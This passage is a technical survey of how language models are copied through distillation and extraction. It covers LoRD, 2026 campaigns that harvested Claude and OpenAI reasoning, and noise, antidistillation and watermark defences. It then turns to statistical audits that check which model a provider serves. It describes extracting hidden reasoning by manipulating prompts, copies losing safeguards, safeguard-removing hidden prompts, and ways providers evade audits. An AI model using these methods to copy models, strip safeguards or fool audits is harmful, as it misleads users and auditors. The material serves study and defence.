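$$\frac{r^3\, O^9\, T^{11}}{\varepsilon^6\, (\Delta^*)^{119}}$$

conditional queries are enough to get within total variation distance ε. For the parity example, with rank 2, a string of 101 bits, a fidelity of 0.32 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 10^90. The direct method described earlier needed 1,500 queries. The bound is so large because it has to cover every distribution with the same rank and fidelity, and because the proof is cautious at every step. It says little about how many queries a method designed for a particular model would need.

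For a large language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the factor O⁹ alone is 10^45. By comparison, the provenance experiment by Kuditipudi and colleagues used 48 million single-token draws, and it only had to rank probabilities.

Liu and Moitra state their main theorem without exponents, but one step of their argument gives an idea of how many samples are needed. To keep the whole distribution within a given distance of the true one, they divide the permitted error by the number of tokens. For a 200-token reply and a total error of 0.05, each next-token distribution has to be accurate to within 0.00025. Even with only two possible tokens, at probabilities 0.731 and 0.269, reducing the standard error to that level takes about 3.1 million samples for a single history. This figure assumes the worst case, in which the errors at all 200 positions add up. Independent errors would partly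 cancel, but the investigator would still have to repeat the estimate for many histories, on a service that permits conditional queries.

Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of their algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced readable but odd text, in which a baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".

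## Training a copy on sampled answers, and using randomness to prevent it

In practice, people copy a large language model by collecting many of its answers and training another model to produce similar ones, rather than by using the algorithms in the previous section. Researchers call this distillation, with the original model as the teacher and the copy as the student. The student is usually a language model that already writes fluently, so training only has to change how it responds.

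### What a student learns from samples

Training adjusts the student's parameters θ to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. For N prompts x₁, x₂ and so on, with answers y₁, y₂ and so on, it minimises the average negative log-probability:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here q is the probability that the student gives to an answer. The copier owns the student and can compute this exactly, so they need nothing from the teacher except text. As the number of answers grows, the average approaches

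$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,H(p_x) + \mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q_x)\,\big]$$

where p_x is the teacher's output distribution for prompt x at the settings used for sampling. The student can't change the first term, the teacher's entropy. The second is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Minimising the loss therefore moves the student towards the teacher's whole distribution, and not just its most common answer. At the amount where the payment assistant approves with probability 0.731, a student that also approves with probability 0.731 has a loss of 0.58. One that approves with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.70. As a student's approval probability approaches 1, its loss grows without limit, because 27% of the recorded answers are REFER.

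A small excess over the minimum loss guarantees a good copy. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). If the student's loss exceeds the teacher's entropy by 0.001 per token, the KL divergence for a 200-token reply is 0.2, so the distance between the two distributions of replies is at most 0.32. But someone who has only text doesn't know the teacher's entropy, so they can't tell whether a loss of 0.70 comes from a poor copy of the payment assistant or a perfect copy of a less predictable assistant.

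### Teacher temperature and coverage

The student learns the distribution its training answers were sampled from, including the effect of the decoding settings. If the payment assistant runs at temperature 0.5, the student learns to approve with probability 0.881 when sampled at temperature 1. If the assistant uses greedy decoding, the student learns to approve every time.

A copier who knows the teacher's temperature can partly undo this. At temperature T, the student learns logit gaps equal to the teacher's divided by T, so running the student at temperature 1/T restores them. In the example, a student run at temperature 2 would approve with probability 0.731 again. This works for every token in a longer reply if the student has learned how the teacher continues after unlikely tokens. Low-temperature data contain few such continuations. A token whose logit is 5 below that of its only alternative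 appears about 670 times in 100,000 draws at temperature 1, but only about five times at 0.5. Truncation may remove the token altogether, in which case no student temperature can restore it.

A selective teacher can still help a small student. The loss heavily penalises a student for giving almost no probability to something the teacher sometimes writes. A student too small to represent all of the teacher's answers therefore spreads its probability widely, including over poor answers that the teacher would rarely give. Cha and Cho (2025) demonstrated the resulting trade-off in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, first with simulated data from several overlapping bell curves and then with SmolLM2, a family of small open language models. In both cases, as they made the teacher more selective, more of the student's samples fell where the original distribution was dense,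 but the student covered less of that distribution. A selective teacher may be better for building a useful assistant, but an auditor who wants to know how often the original gives unusual answers should avoid one.

### One answer per prompt or many

A copier with a fixed budget can send many different prompts once each, or fewer prompts several times. Suppose they choose M prompts at random and collect m answers to each. For a quantity that all the prompts share, such as the average approval rate, the variance of the estimate is

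$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Mm}$$

where σ_b² is the variance of the approval probability between prompts, and σ_w² is the average variance of single answers to the same prompt. The budget fixes the product Mm, so repeating prompts increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged. If half of all payments get approved overall, with σ_b² = 0.09 and σ_w² = 0.16, then 600 answers to different prompts give a standard error of 0.02. Six prompts with 100 answers each give 0.12.

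A student benefits from varied prompts for the same reason, as long as it generalises from one prompt to similar ones. A flexible student can instead memorise the answers it sees. At p = 0.731, if it sees one answer to a prompt and learns to repeat it with certainty, its average error on that prompt will be 0.39 in total variation distance. With 16 answers per prompt, memorising the frequencies would reduce the average error to about 0.09. Repeats are therefore useful when prompts are scarce, or when the copier needs accurate probabilities for a few particular prompts. The copier can also use them to estimate the teacher's entropy on those prompts, and so how low the loss can go.

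### LoRD and the preference for one answer

In *“Yes, My LoRD.” Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of training is poorly suited to modern chat models. Developers usually finish training these models with reinforcement learning on human preferences, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Their method, Locality Reinforced Distillation (LoRD), imitates this process without human raters.

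For each prompt, the copier records the teacher's answer and has the student write two answers of its own. After a training step, the program checks how much the probability of each student answer has changed. It labels the one with the larger increase y⁺ and the other y⁻. The idea is that an answer that becomes more probable as the student moves towards the teacher probably resembles the teacher's answer. If y⁺ fails to meet set thresholds, the program uses the teacher's answer in its place, which mostly happens early in training. The loss is

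$$\ln\frac{P(y^-)}{P(y^+)} + \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\ln\frac{P(y^-)}{P(y_{\text{teacher}})}\right)$$

where P is the student's probability. The first term raises y⁺ relative to y⁻. The second does the same for the teacher's answer, and the clip function limits its influence.

Liang and colleagues argue that this saves queries because the student explores alternative answers by itself. They calculate that ordinary training would need V^R answers per prompt to cover every reply of R tokens from a vocabulary of V, while LoRD needs a constant number. The comparison overstates LoRD's advantage, since ordinary training also generalises and nobody tries to collect every possible reply. Both totals also count every possible prompt, so neither is a practical number of queries.

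The experimental results are more persuasive. The team tested LoRD on 12 datasets covering five language tasks and two alignment tasks, using a student with 8 billion parameters and a commercial teacher that they estimated to have 175 billion. The student's scores were statistically similar to the teacher's on tasks that needed no extra knowledge, such as turning structured data into sentences, and up to 3 percentage points lower on translation and question answering.

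These scores don't show that the student reproduced the teacher's distribution, and the loss gives a reason to doubt it. Suppose the student's two answers are APPROVE and REFER, and y⁺ is whichever matches the teacher's sampled answer. The full method passes the loss through a sigmoid function. If we keep only the first term, the expected loss for a student that approves with probability a is

$$0.731(1-a) + 0.269a = 0.731 - 0.462a$$

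This is lowest at a = 1, so the student would learn to approve every time, whereas the ordinary loss is lowest at a = 0.731. Clipping and a limited number of training steps may stop the student before it reaches a = 1. Liang and colleagues state that LoRD and ordinary training reach the same distribution, but only when the loss converges to zero. When the teacher varies its answers, the ordinary loss can reach zero only if the student memorises the recorded answers.

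### Similar scores, different behaviour

An auditor needs to know a copy's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the original model, but a benchmark score measures only accuracy. Two models that each answer 80% of questions correctly could fail on entirely different questions, in which case exactly one of them would be right on 40% of the test. Even if they failed on the same questions, they could give different wrong answers, or give the same answers with different probabilities.

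A copy can also differ from the original in what it refuses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the safeguards of its Claude models do not transfer to models distilled from them. It also says that, in the company's own research, distillation passed on dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. If that is right, a student can match its teacher on coding tests and still answer requests that the teacher would refuse. This may be because a copier who collects only coding answers has no samples of how the teacher responds to dangerous requests, so the student can minimise its loss without learning to respond in the same way.

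### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Commercial interest in distillation is large, although most figures come from companies that say they are its victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five of them.

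| Company | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
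| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but not every exchange is a new training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Zhipu and Xiaomi also used Claude to grade answers.

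The copiers mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the text it writes before an answer. This fits the earlier formula for a model that reasons first. A student trained on final answers learns only the average over all lines of reasoning, such as an approval rate of 0.731, while one trained on the reasoning can learn how often the teacher takes each line and where it leads. Training on the reasoning also provides many more tokens per request. Anthropic normally withholds the full reasoning, and says several companies manipulated their prompts or reused data from earlier conversations to recover it.

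OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, reported a similar attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its own models. The company said the operators had not broken its encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI observed 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, linked related activity to more than 15,000 users, and said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether all the operators belonged to a single actor. OpenAI did not publish a success rate for the attempts.

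#### How much of this is independently confirmed

Both companies compete with those they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for restricting chip exports to China. In its February account, Anthropic says it identified the accused companies from internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that industry partners corroborated this in some cases. The account doesn't include the underlying records. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for naming Moonshot.

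Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. That denial concerned one model and came before the two September accounts, so it doesn't cover all the claims in them. Z.ai had not replied to a request for comment when Reuters reported on Anthropic's October announcement.

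The US government supports the general accusation. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies said these companies had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. These totals are too vague to check Anthropic's counts against. The agencies also stressed that distillation is a legitimate technique.

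There is better independent evidence that the hidden reasoning was vulnerable. According to Tom's Hardware, the August paper *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that researchers recovered hidden reasoning from commercial services in early July. They tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could no longer launch the same attacks after the providers acknowledged their report. OpenAI confirmed that the weaknesses reported to it were real. This shows that outsiders could extract the reasoning, but not who did so on a large scale or how much models trained on it gained.

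#### Defences that restrict access

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence suggesting that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that the company claimed a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its safety system. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so part of the fall could reflect distillers getting better at hiding.

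OpenAI tested its defences with automated attacks that tried to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, these attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its first protections, but only 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. These results don't measure distillation from visible answers, which any paying customer can still collect.

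Some of these defences also limit honest users. On several recent Claude models, Anthropic no longer lets new API accounts edit the messages, tools or system prompt around a block of reasoning during a conversation. It acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses. For example, an auditor might keep the payment assistant's reasoning fixed and change one earlier message to see whether the decision changes. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google probably also stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation.

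### Random errors as a defence

A provider could instead leave access open and make the answers less reliable. Suppose the payment assistant uses greedy decoding, and its provider reverses 30% of the answers at random, independently each time. Hoeffding's inequality shows that if a question is repeated 58 times, the majority answer matches the original with at least 99% probability. An exact calculation shows that 31 repeats are enough. The table shows how the bound grows with the share of reversed answers.

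| Answers reversed | Repeats that are enough for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15 |
| 20% | 26 |
| 30% | 58 |
| 40% | 231 |
| 45% | 922 |

The first column is also the error rate for an honest customer who asks once. At 45%, the assistant is almost useless to that customer, but a copier can still recover the original answer with about 900 short requests.

If the assistant samples its answers, the copier can correct for the reversals. Reversing 30% of answers changes an approval probability of p to 0.3 + 0.4p, so 0.731 becomes 0.592. Subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 0.4 recovers p, but multiplies the sampling error by 2.5. Estimating p to within 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes about 2,320 answers instead of 303. The copier must know the reversal rate, which they could estimate from requests that the assistant would otherwise always approve.

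A student trained on the noisy answers may not need repeats. In this case it learns to approve with probability 0.592, so its more likely answer is still APPROVE. If the provider reverses fewer than half of the answers, a well-trained student under greedy decoding returns the answer the assistant would have been more likely to give without the noise.

#### Noisy answers and linear classifiers

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, analysed this defence for simpler models. They treated extraction as active learning, in which the learner chooses its own questions. Their main example is the linear classifier

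$$f_w(x) = \mathrm{sign}(\langle w, x\rangle)$$

which multiplies each feature in x by a weight in w, adds up the results and answers according to whether the total is positive or negative.

With d features and an allowed error of ε, a learner that receives random examples needs on the order of d/ε examples. Under certain assumptions about the data, a learner that chooses its questions needs only about d ln(1/ε). With ten features and an error of 1%, these expressions give 1,000 and 46, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors. Choosing the questions reduces the number needed because it allows the same kind of search that found the payment assistant's greedy threshold in six requests.

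Randomly reversed answers make a simple search fail, but repeating each question fixes this. If the provider reverses 30% of answers, asking each of the six questions 80 times, or 480 requests in total, is enough to get all six answers right with 99% probability. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. Without a defence, extracting most linear classifiers cost $0.09 at Amazon's listed price of $0.0001 per prediction, or about 900 queries. When the server randomised its answers at a rate that didn't depend on the input, the cost rose about fortyfold but was still only $3.65, or about 36,500 queries.

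This setting favours the copier because the classifier has one correct answer per input, the copier knows that the classifier is linear, and the server accepts any input the copier invents. A language model meets none of these conditions fully, so the dollar figures don't apply to it. The argument about repetition still applies, because it requires only that the errors be independent and affect fewer than half of the answers.

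A provider can also vary the noise with the input. Adding most of it near the boundary between the two answers makes the answers a search depends on less reliable, while customers with clear-cut cases rarely notice. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that defences of this general kind resisted the existing search methods better, but a learner using ordinary passive examples could still extract the model. They conclude that a provider might have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction.

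At temperature 1, the payment assistant behaves this way without any deliberate defence, because its answers are most random near the threshold. That randomness made the simple search fail, but fitting a curve to answers over a range of amounts still worked.

#### Noise that repetition cannot remove

The provider can stop copiers from averaging out the noise by fixing it for each input. It could use a secret key to choose which 30% of possible requests always get a reversed answer. Repeating a request would then reveal nothing beyond the first answer.

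A copier can get around this by averaging over similar inputs. The assistant would treat payments of $3,001, $3,002 and $3,003 almost identically, but whether the key reverses the answer is independent for each amount. Across many amounts, the approval rate under greedy decoding would be 70% below the threshold and 30% above it, so the copier could still find the threshold. For text, the copier can make small changes to the wording instead. But an honest customer whose answer is reversed can't correct it by asking again, and has no reason to ask about a slightly different payment.

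The provider could instead reverse answers for whole groups of similar requests, such as all payments between $3,000 and $3,100. Averaging over neighbouring requests then fails too. But the assistant now refers every payment in that range, for customers as well as copiers. A copier who reproduces this new rule has a faithful copy of the service as sold, though not of the model behind it.

#### Lower bounds for perturbed outputs

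*Fundamental Limits of Language Model Distillation under Stochastic Output Perturbations*, a theoretical paper from 2025, derives lower bounds on the error of a student model that approximates a teacher from a finite number of randomly perturbed answers. The bounds depend on the size of the perturbation and the number of queries. For certain kinds of perturbation, the paper concludes that no student limited to a polynomial number of queries can reduce its error below a constant.

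The restriction to certain perturbations is essential. Independent reversals at a constant rate below one half can't produce such a barrier for a single yes-or-no answer, because enough repeats remove their effect. The perturbation has to destroy information, as truncation does. With top-p at 0.7, the payment assistant approves every time whether its underlying probability is 0.731 or 0.99. A copier sees identical answers in both cases, so however many they collect, they must give the same estimate, which will be off by at least 0.13 in one case.

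This error is measured against the unperturbed model, whose distribution honest users don't get either. In the truncation example they may not mind, because they want the usual answer, but a student trained on the truncated answers also gives them that. The bound protects the teacher's hidden probabilities, which matter to an auditor, but not the service a competitor would want to sell.

### Sampling designed to spoil training data

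Noise might do more damage if the provider chose it to be unhelpful for training. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The provider keeps a stand-in for the unknown student and estimates, for each possible next token, how much training on it would worsen the stand-in's performance on some task. It then samples from

$$p_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{z_i}{T} + \lambda \Delta_i\right)$$

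where Δᵢ is the estimated damage from token i, and λ sets how strongly the provider favours damaging tokens. When several tokens would serve the reader about equally well, the method prefers the one that teaches the student least.

In tests on mathematical problems, students trained on this text did worse than students trained on ordinary samples from a teacher of similar accuracy. Targeted changes can therefore give a better trade-off between protection and accuracy than raising the temperature. But increasing λ eventually makes the teacher less accurate too. The protection also depends on the real student responding to training much as the stand-in does.

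Providers can also use the randomness of sampling to detect copying after the fact. A watermark slightly changes which tokens the model samples, in a pattern that readers don't notice but a statistical test can detect. A student trained on watermarked text may inherit the pattern, which is evidence of the source of its training data. Liang and colleagues argue that LoRD weakens this evidence, because the student learns mainly from its own answers and uses the teacher's to choose between them. Some of the watermark can still transfer, because the second term of the loss trains the student on the teacher's text. Reducing that term's weight transfers less of the watermark but also removes some of the guidance that keeps training stable.

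## Testing whether two models behave alike

A company that pays a provider to run its payment assistant may want to check that the provider is still running the promised model. The provider could save money by substituting a smaller model or by quantizing the original (storing its weights with fewer digits). Someone who has built a surrogate may also want to check how well it matches the original.

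Comparing one answer from each model isn't enough to tell whether they behave alike. The payment assistant approves with probability 0.731, so even a perfect copy would match it only 61% of the time. A model that approves with probability 0.60 would match it almost as often, 55% of the time.

Statisticians treat this as a two-sample test, in which the null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. The investigator calculates how far apart the samples are and rejects the null hypothesis if the distance is larger than chance would usually produce. Rejecting it when the models are the same is a false alarm, and the investigator chooses the false alarm rate beforehand, often 5%. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the models differ. If the assistant's approval rate fell from 0.731 to 0.60, a test with 100 answers from each version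 would detect the change about half the time, and one with 300 from each would detect it about 93% of the time.

### Comparing samples of text

Approval rates are easy to compare because there are only two possible answers. With longer answers, most strings occur only once. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare how similar the texts are. If both samples come from the same distribution, texts from different samples should be as similar, on average, as texts from the same sample. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures any departure from this:

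$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here y and y′ are two answers from the reference model, z and z′ are two answers from the service, and k is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two texts are. The test compares only answers to the same prompt and averages the results over prompts. Gao and colleagues prefer a kernel that counts the positions where two texts have the same token. It is closely related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where they differ.

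Suppose the reference model returns "Approve today" twice and "Approve now" once, and the service returns "Refer today" twice and "Refer now" once. Within the reference sample, the identical pair matches at two positions and the other two pairs match at one each, so the average is 4/3 matches per pair. The service's sample has the same average. The nine pairs of one reference answer and one service answer have five matches in total, an average of 5/9. The MMD is 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 5/9, or about 1.56.

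A permutation test shows whether an MMD of 1.56 is unusually large. The investigator mixes the six answers, divides them into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways, and recalculates the MMD each time. Only the original division and its mirror image reach 1.56, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Six answers are too few for a test at the 5% level, even though the two samples have no answer in common. With four answers on each side there are 70 divisions, so the p-value could be as low as 0.03. For larger samples, software uses a random selection of the divisions. An investigator who can sample the reference model freely can instead draw many pairs of samples from it and see how large the MMD becomes by chance. Gao and colleagues did this in their main experiments.

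The kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. Suppose the reference returns "Approve now" and "Refer today" equally often, and the service returns "Approve today" and "Refer now" equally often. Each word is equally common at each position in both models, so the true MMD is zero, although the models never give the same answer. A kernel that counts only exact matches between whole texts would detect this difference, but it has little power with small samples of long texts, which may contain no exact matches.

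To measure the test's power, Gao and colleagues had models continue Wikipedia passages for up to 50 tokens. They used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 answers from each side. The table shows, for four of the models, how often the test detected each of three kinds of change at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit quantization | 8-bit quantization | False alarms |
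|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The same kind of change can be easy to detect in one model and almost undetectable in another. The test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through the training data, even when the training data was code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. It detected every substitution of one model for another except between closely related Llama models, where its power was about 75%.

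#### An audit of commercial services

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers, all offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They ran the published weights at two commonly accepted levels of precision and rejected an endpoint only if its answers differed from both, with a false alarm rate of 1%. They repeated each test on ten samples, and an endpoint failed if the test rejected it at least half the time. Eleven of the 31 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

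All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and example texts suggested that their answers were less varied than the reference model's. On Wikipedia passages, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A failure doesn't show what the provider changed or whether the service got worse. On coding problems, the size of the MMD accounted for only 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed.

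Passing the test is also inconclusive. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, even though the company had disclosed that it used quantization. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper declares this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

### Ranking each answer against a reference

The MMD test sends the same prompts repeatedly, so a dishonest provider could recognise the pattern and answer those requests with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. But the auditor must have a local copy of the reference model, generate about 100 answers per prompt with it, and read its token probabilities.

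The auditor gives every answer a score based on how the reference model ranks its tokens. The most likely token at a position has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero. The auditor then finds where the service's answer falls among the reference answers:

$$r = \frac{\text{number with lower scores} + U \times \text{number tied}}{100}$$

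where U is a random number between 0 and 1. If 83 reference answers score lower and four tie, r is somewhere between 0.83 and 0.87. If the service runs the reference model with the same settings, r should be about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A service running at a lower temperature would choose top-ranked tokens more often, and its values would cluster near zero.

The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how unevenly the values from n prompts are spread:

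$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(r_{(j)} - \frac{j-\tfrac{1}{2}}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Here r₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th smallest value. With four prompts, the evenly spaced values 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give 0.02, and four values of 0.1 give 0.97.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent only some of their requests to an altered model. They measured each test's power as this share rose from none to all, then averaged the results. A test whose power never rose above its 5% false alarm rate would score about 0.05. Both tests in the table used 100 answers from the service.

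| Change to the model | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden prompt that removes safeguards (six cases) | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

The rank-based test did better on 4-bit quantization and hidden prompts, but neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantization.

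The tests can also be sensitive to different kinds of difference. On Hugging Face's service for Mistral 7B, the MMD test rejected in every trial and the rank-based test in only 19%. Zhu and colleagues found that the service omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the MMD test rejected in 21% of trials. A missing space might affect a program that reads the answers, but it is not evidence about which model the provider is running.

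Zhu and colleagues had not yet tested the method on providers that know about it and reroute prompts likely to expose them. The method also requires a local copy of the model, so it can't be used on models whose weights are secret.

### Removing the sampling variation with a shared seed

Both tests need many answers because two copies of the same model can legitimately answer differently. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of this variation by using the same random seed as the provider. Many programs that serve language models sample by adding random noise gᵢ to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total, zᵢ + Tgᵢ. With the right kind of noise, this is equivalent to drawing from the softmax probabilities. An auditor who has the same model, settings and seed can reproduce the noise and work out which token the service should have returned. For a returned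 token c, the score is

$$\delta = \max_i\,(z_i + T g_i) - (z_c + T g_c)$$

Suppose the payment assistant runs at temperature 1 with logits of 1 for APPROVE and 0 for REFER, and the seed produces noise of 0.2 and 0.9. Adding the noise to the logits gives totals of 1.2 and 0.9, so the service should return APPROVE, which scores 0. REFER would score 0.3, the difference between the totals. The assistant answers REFER 27% of the time, so that answer would be unremarkable to an auditor without the seed, but it is evidence of a change to one who has it. A score of 0.001 could come from the rounding differences behind system nondeterminism, so the auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares that average with averages from hardware and software they consider acceptable.

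In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched when the provider ran the model correctly. The test distinguished 4-bit quantization from correct operation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting 8-bit compression of the stored data about earlier tokens usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because most tokens still match after such a small change.

Accepting more kinds of hardware makes the test less sensitive. When the auditor accepted two types of processor, the basic test could not reliably detect that Qwen3-30B-A3B was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. When the auditor used the same setup as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

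If the provider doesn't share its seed, the auditor can calculate how improbable the service's tokens are on average under the reference model. Karvonen and colleagues found that detecting changes such as quantization this way takes about five to ten times as many samples as it does with the seed. A dishonest provider can also defeat this test by adjusting the temperature of a quantized model until the average matches. This reduced detection almost to chance. If the service allows greedy output, the auditor can request that instead, which needs no seed.

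| Test | What the service provides | What the auditor needs for comparison | Amount of data in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Several answers per prompt | Text from the reference model or from the same service at an earlier date | 250 answers from each side |
| Rank-based | One answer per prompt | A local copy with token probabilities | 100 answers from the service and 10,000 from the copy |
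| DiFR | Tokens and the seed, or greedy output | A local copy with the same sampling method | 300 tokens for 4-bit quantization, thousands for smaller changes |

Only MMD and B3IT, the method based on border inputs, work for a model with secret weights. MMD works because an auditor can compare today's answers with last month's. B3IT is cheaper if the service allows very low temperatures.

### Describing the differences in words

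A rejection shows that the assistant has changed, but not whether it now approves more duplicate invoices or merely writes shorter explanations. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, February 2026) compares two automatic ways of finding such differences.

In the simpler method, a language model reads both models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users and notes the differences. A program groups similar notes, and a language model summarises each group as one hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables". The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers ran both sets of answers through a separate open model with a sparse autoencoder, picked out features that were active more often for one set, and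 had a language model describe them in words. Both methods need only text from the models being compared.

Kempf and colleagues checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A language model judged which model's answer fitted the hypothesis better, or whether the hypothesis applied to neither. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts where it applied, and its accuracy is the share of those where it pointed to the right model. A hypothesis that applies to 4% of prompts and is always right gives one model a lead of 4 percentage points, as does one that applies to every prompt and is right 52% of the time, so a single combined score can make the two look the same.

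The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency in all three comparisons. In the first, both found that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. One hypothesis about this harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). Only the simpler method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 496.

The second comparison was between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing them rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The simpler method described the change as tables that organised information, whereas the autoencoder method described it as more vertical bars and hyphens. The simpler method's descriptions were generally at a more useful level of abstraction for a reader, but the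 autoencoder method was good at finding specific formatting changes.

Neither method succeeded in the third comparison, where the researchers had fine-tuned a model to assume its user was female. Both detected side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts, so no method based only on those answers could have been expected to find it.

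#### Controlling false discoveries

A language model asked to list differences will probably list some even when both samples come from the same model. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (May 2026), Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues test each proposed difference on new answers. They sort prompts into groups by topic. For each group, a language model reads 20 answers from the original model and 20 from the modified one, and writes one hypothesis about how they differ. A second language model is given the hypothesis and one new answer, without being told which model wrote the answer, and rates from 0 to 100 how well it fits the description of the original model. The hypothesis passes if these ratings separate the two models' answers significantly better than chance.

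With 135 hypotheses and no real differences, testing each at the 5% level would produce about seven false discoveries. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to prevent this. It sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M} \times 0.05$$

That hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values pass, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries among them to at most 5%.

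They first tested the method on known differences by instructing a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as someone interested in music. In every run, at least one passing hypothesis identified the persona, even though the prompts were about other topics. But nearly every hypothesis passed, and on average only 65% identified the persona. The others typically described related but vaguer traits. The method recovered opposition to LGBTQ rights from only 10% of the prompt groups, probably because the model was reluctant to express it.

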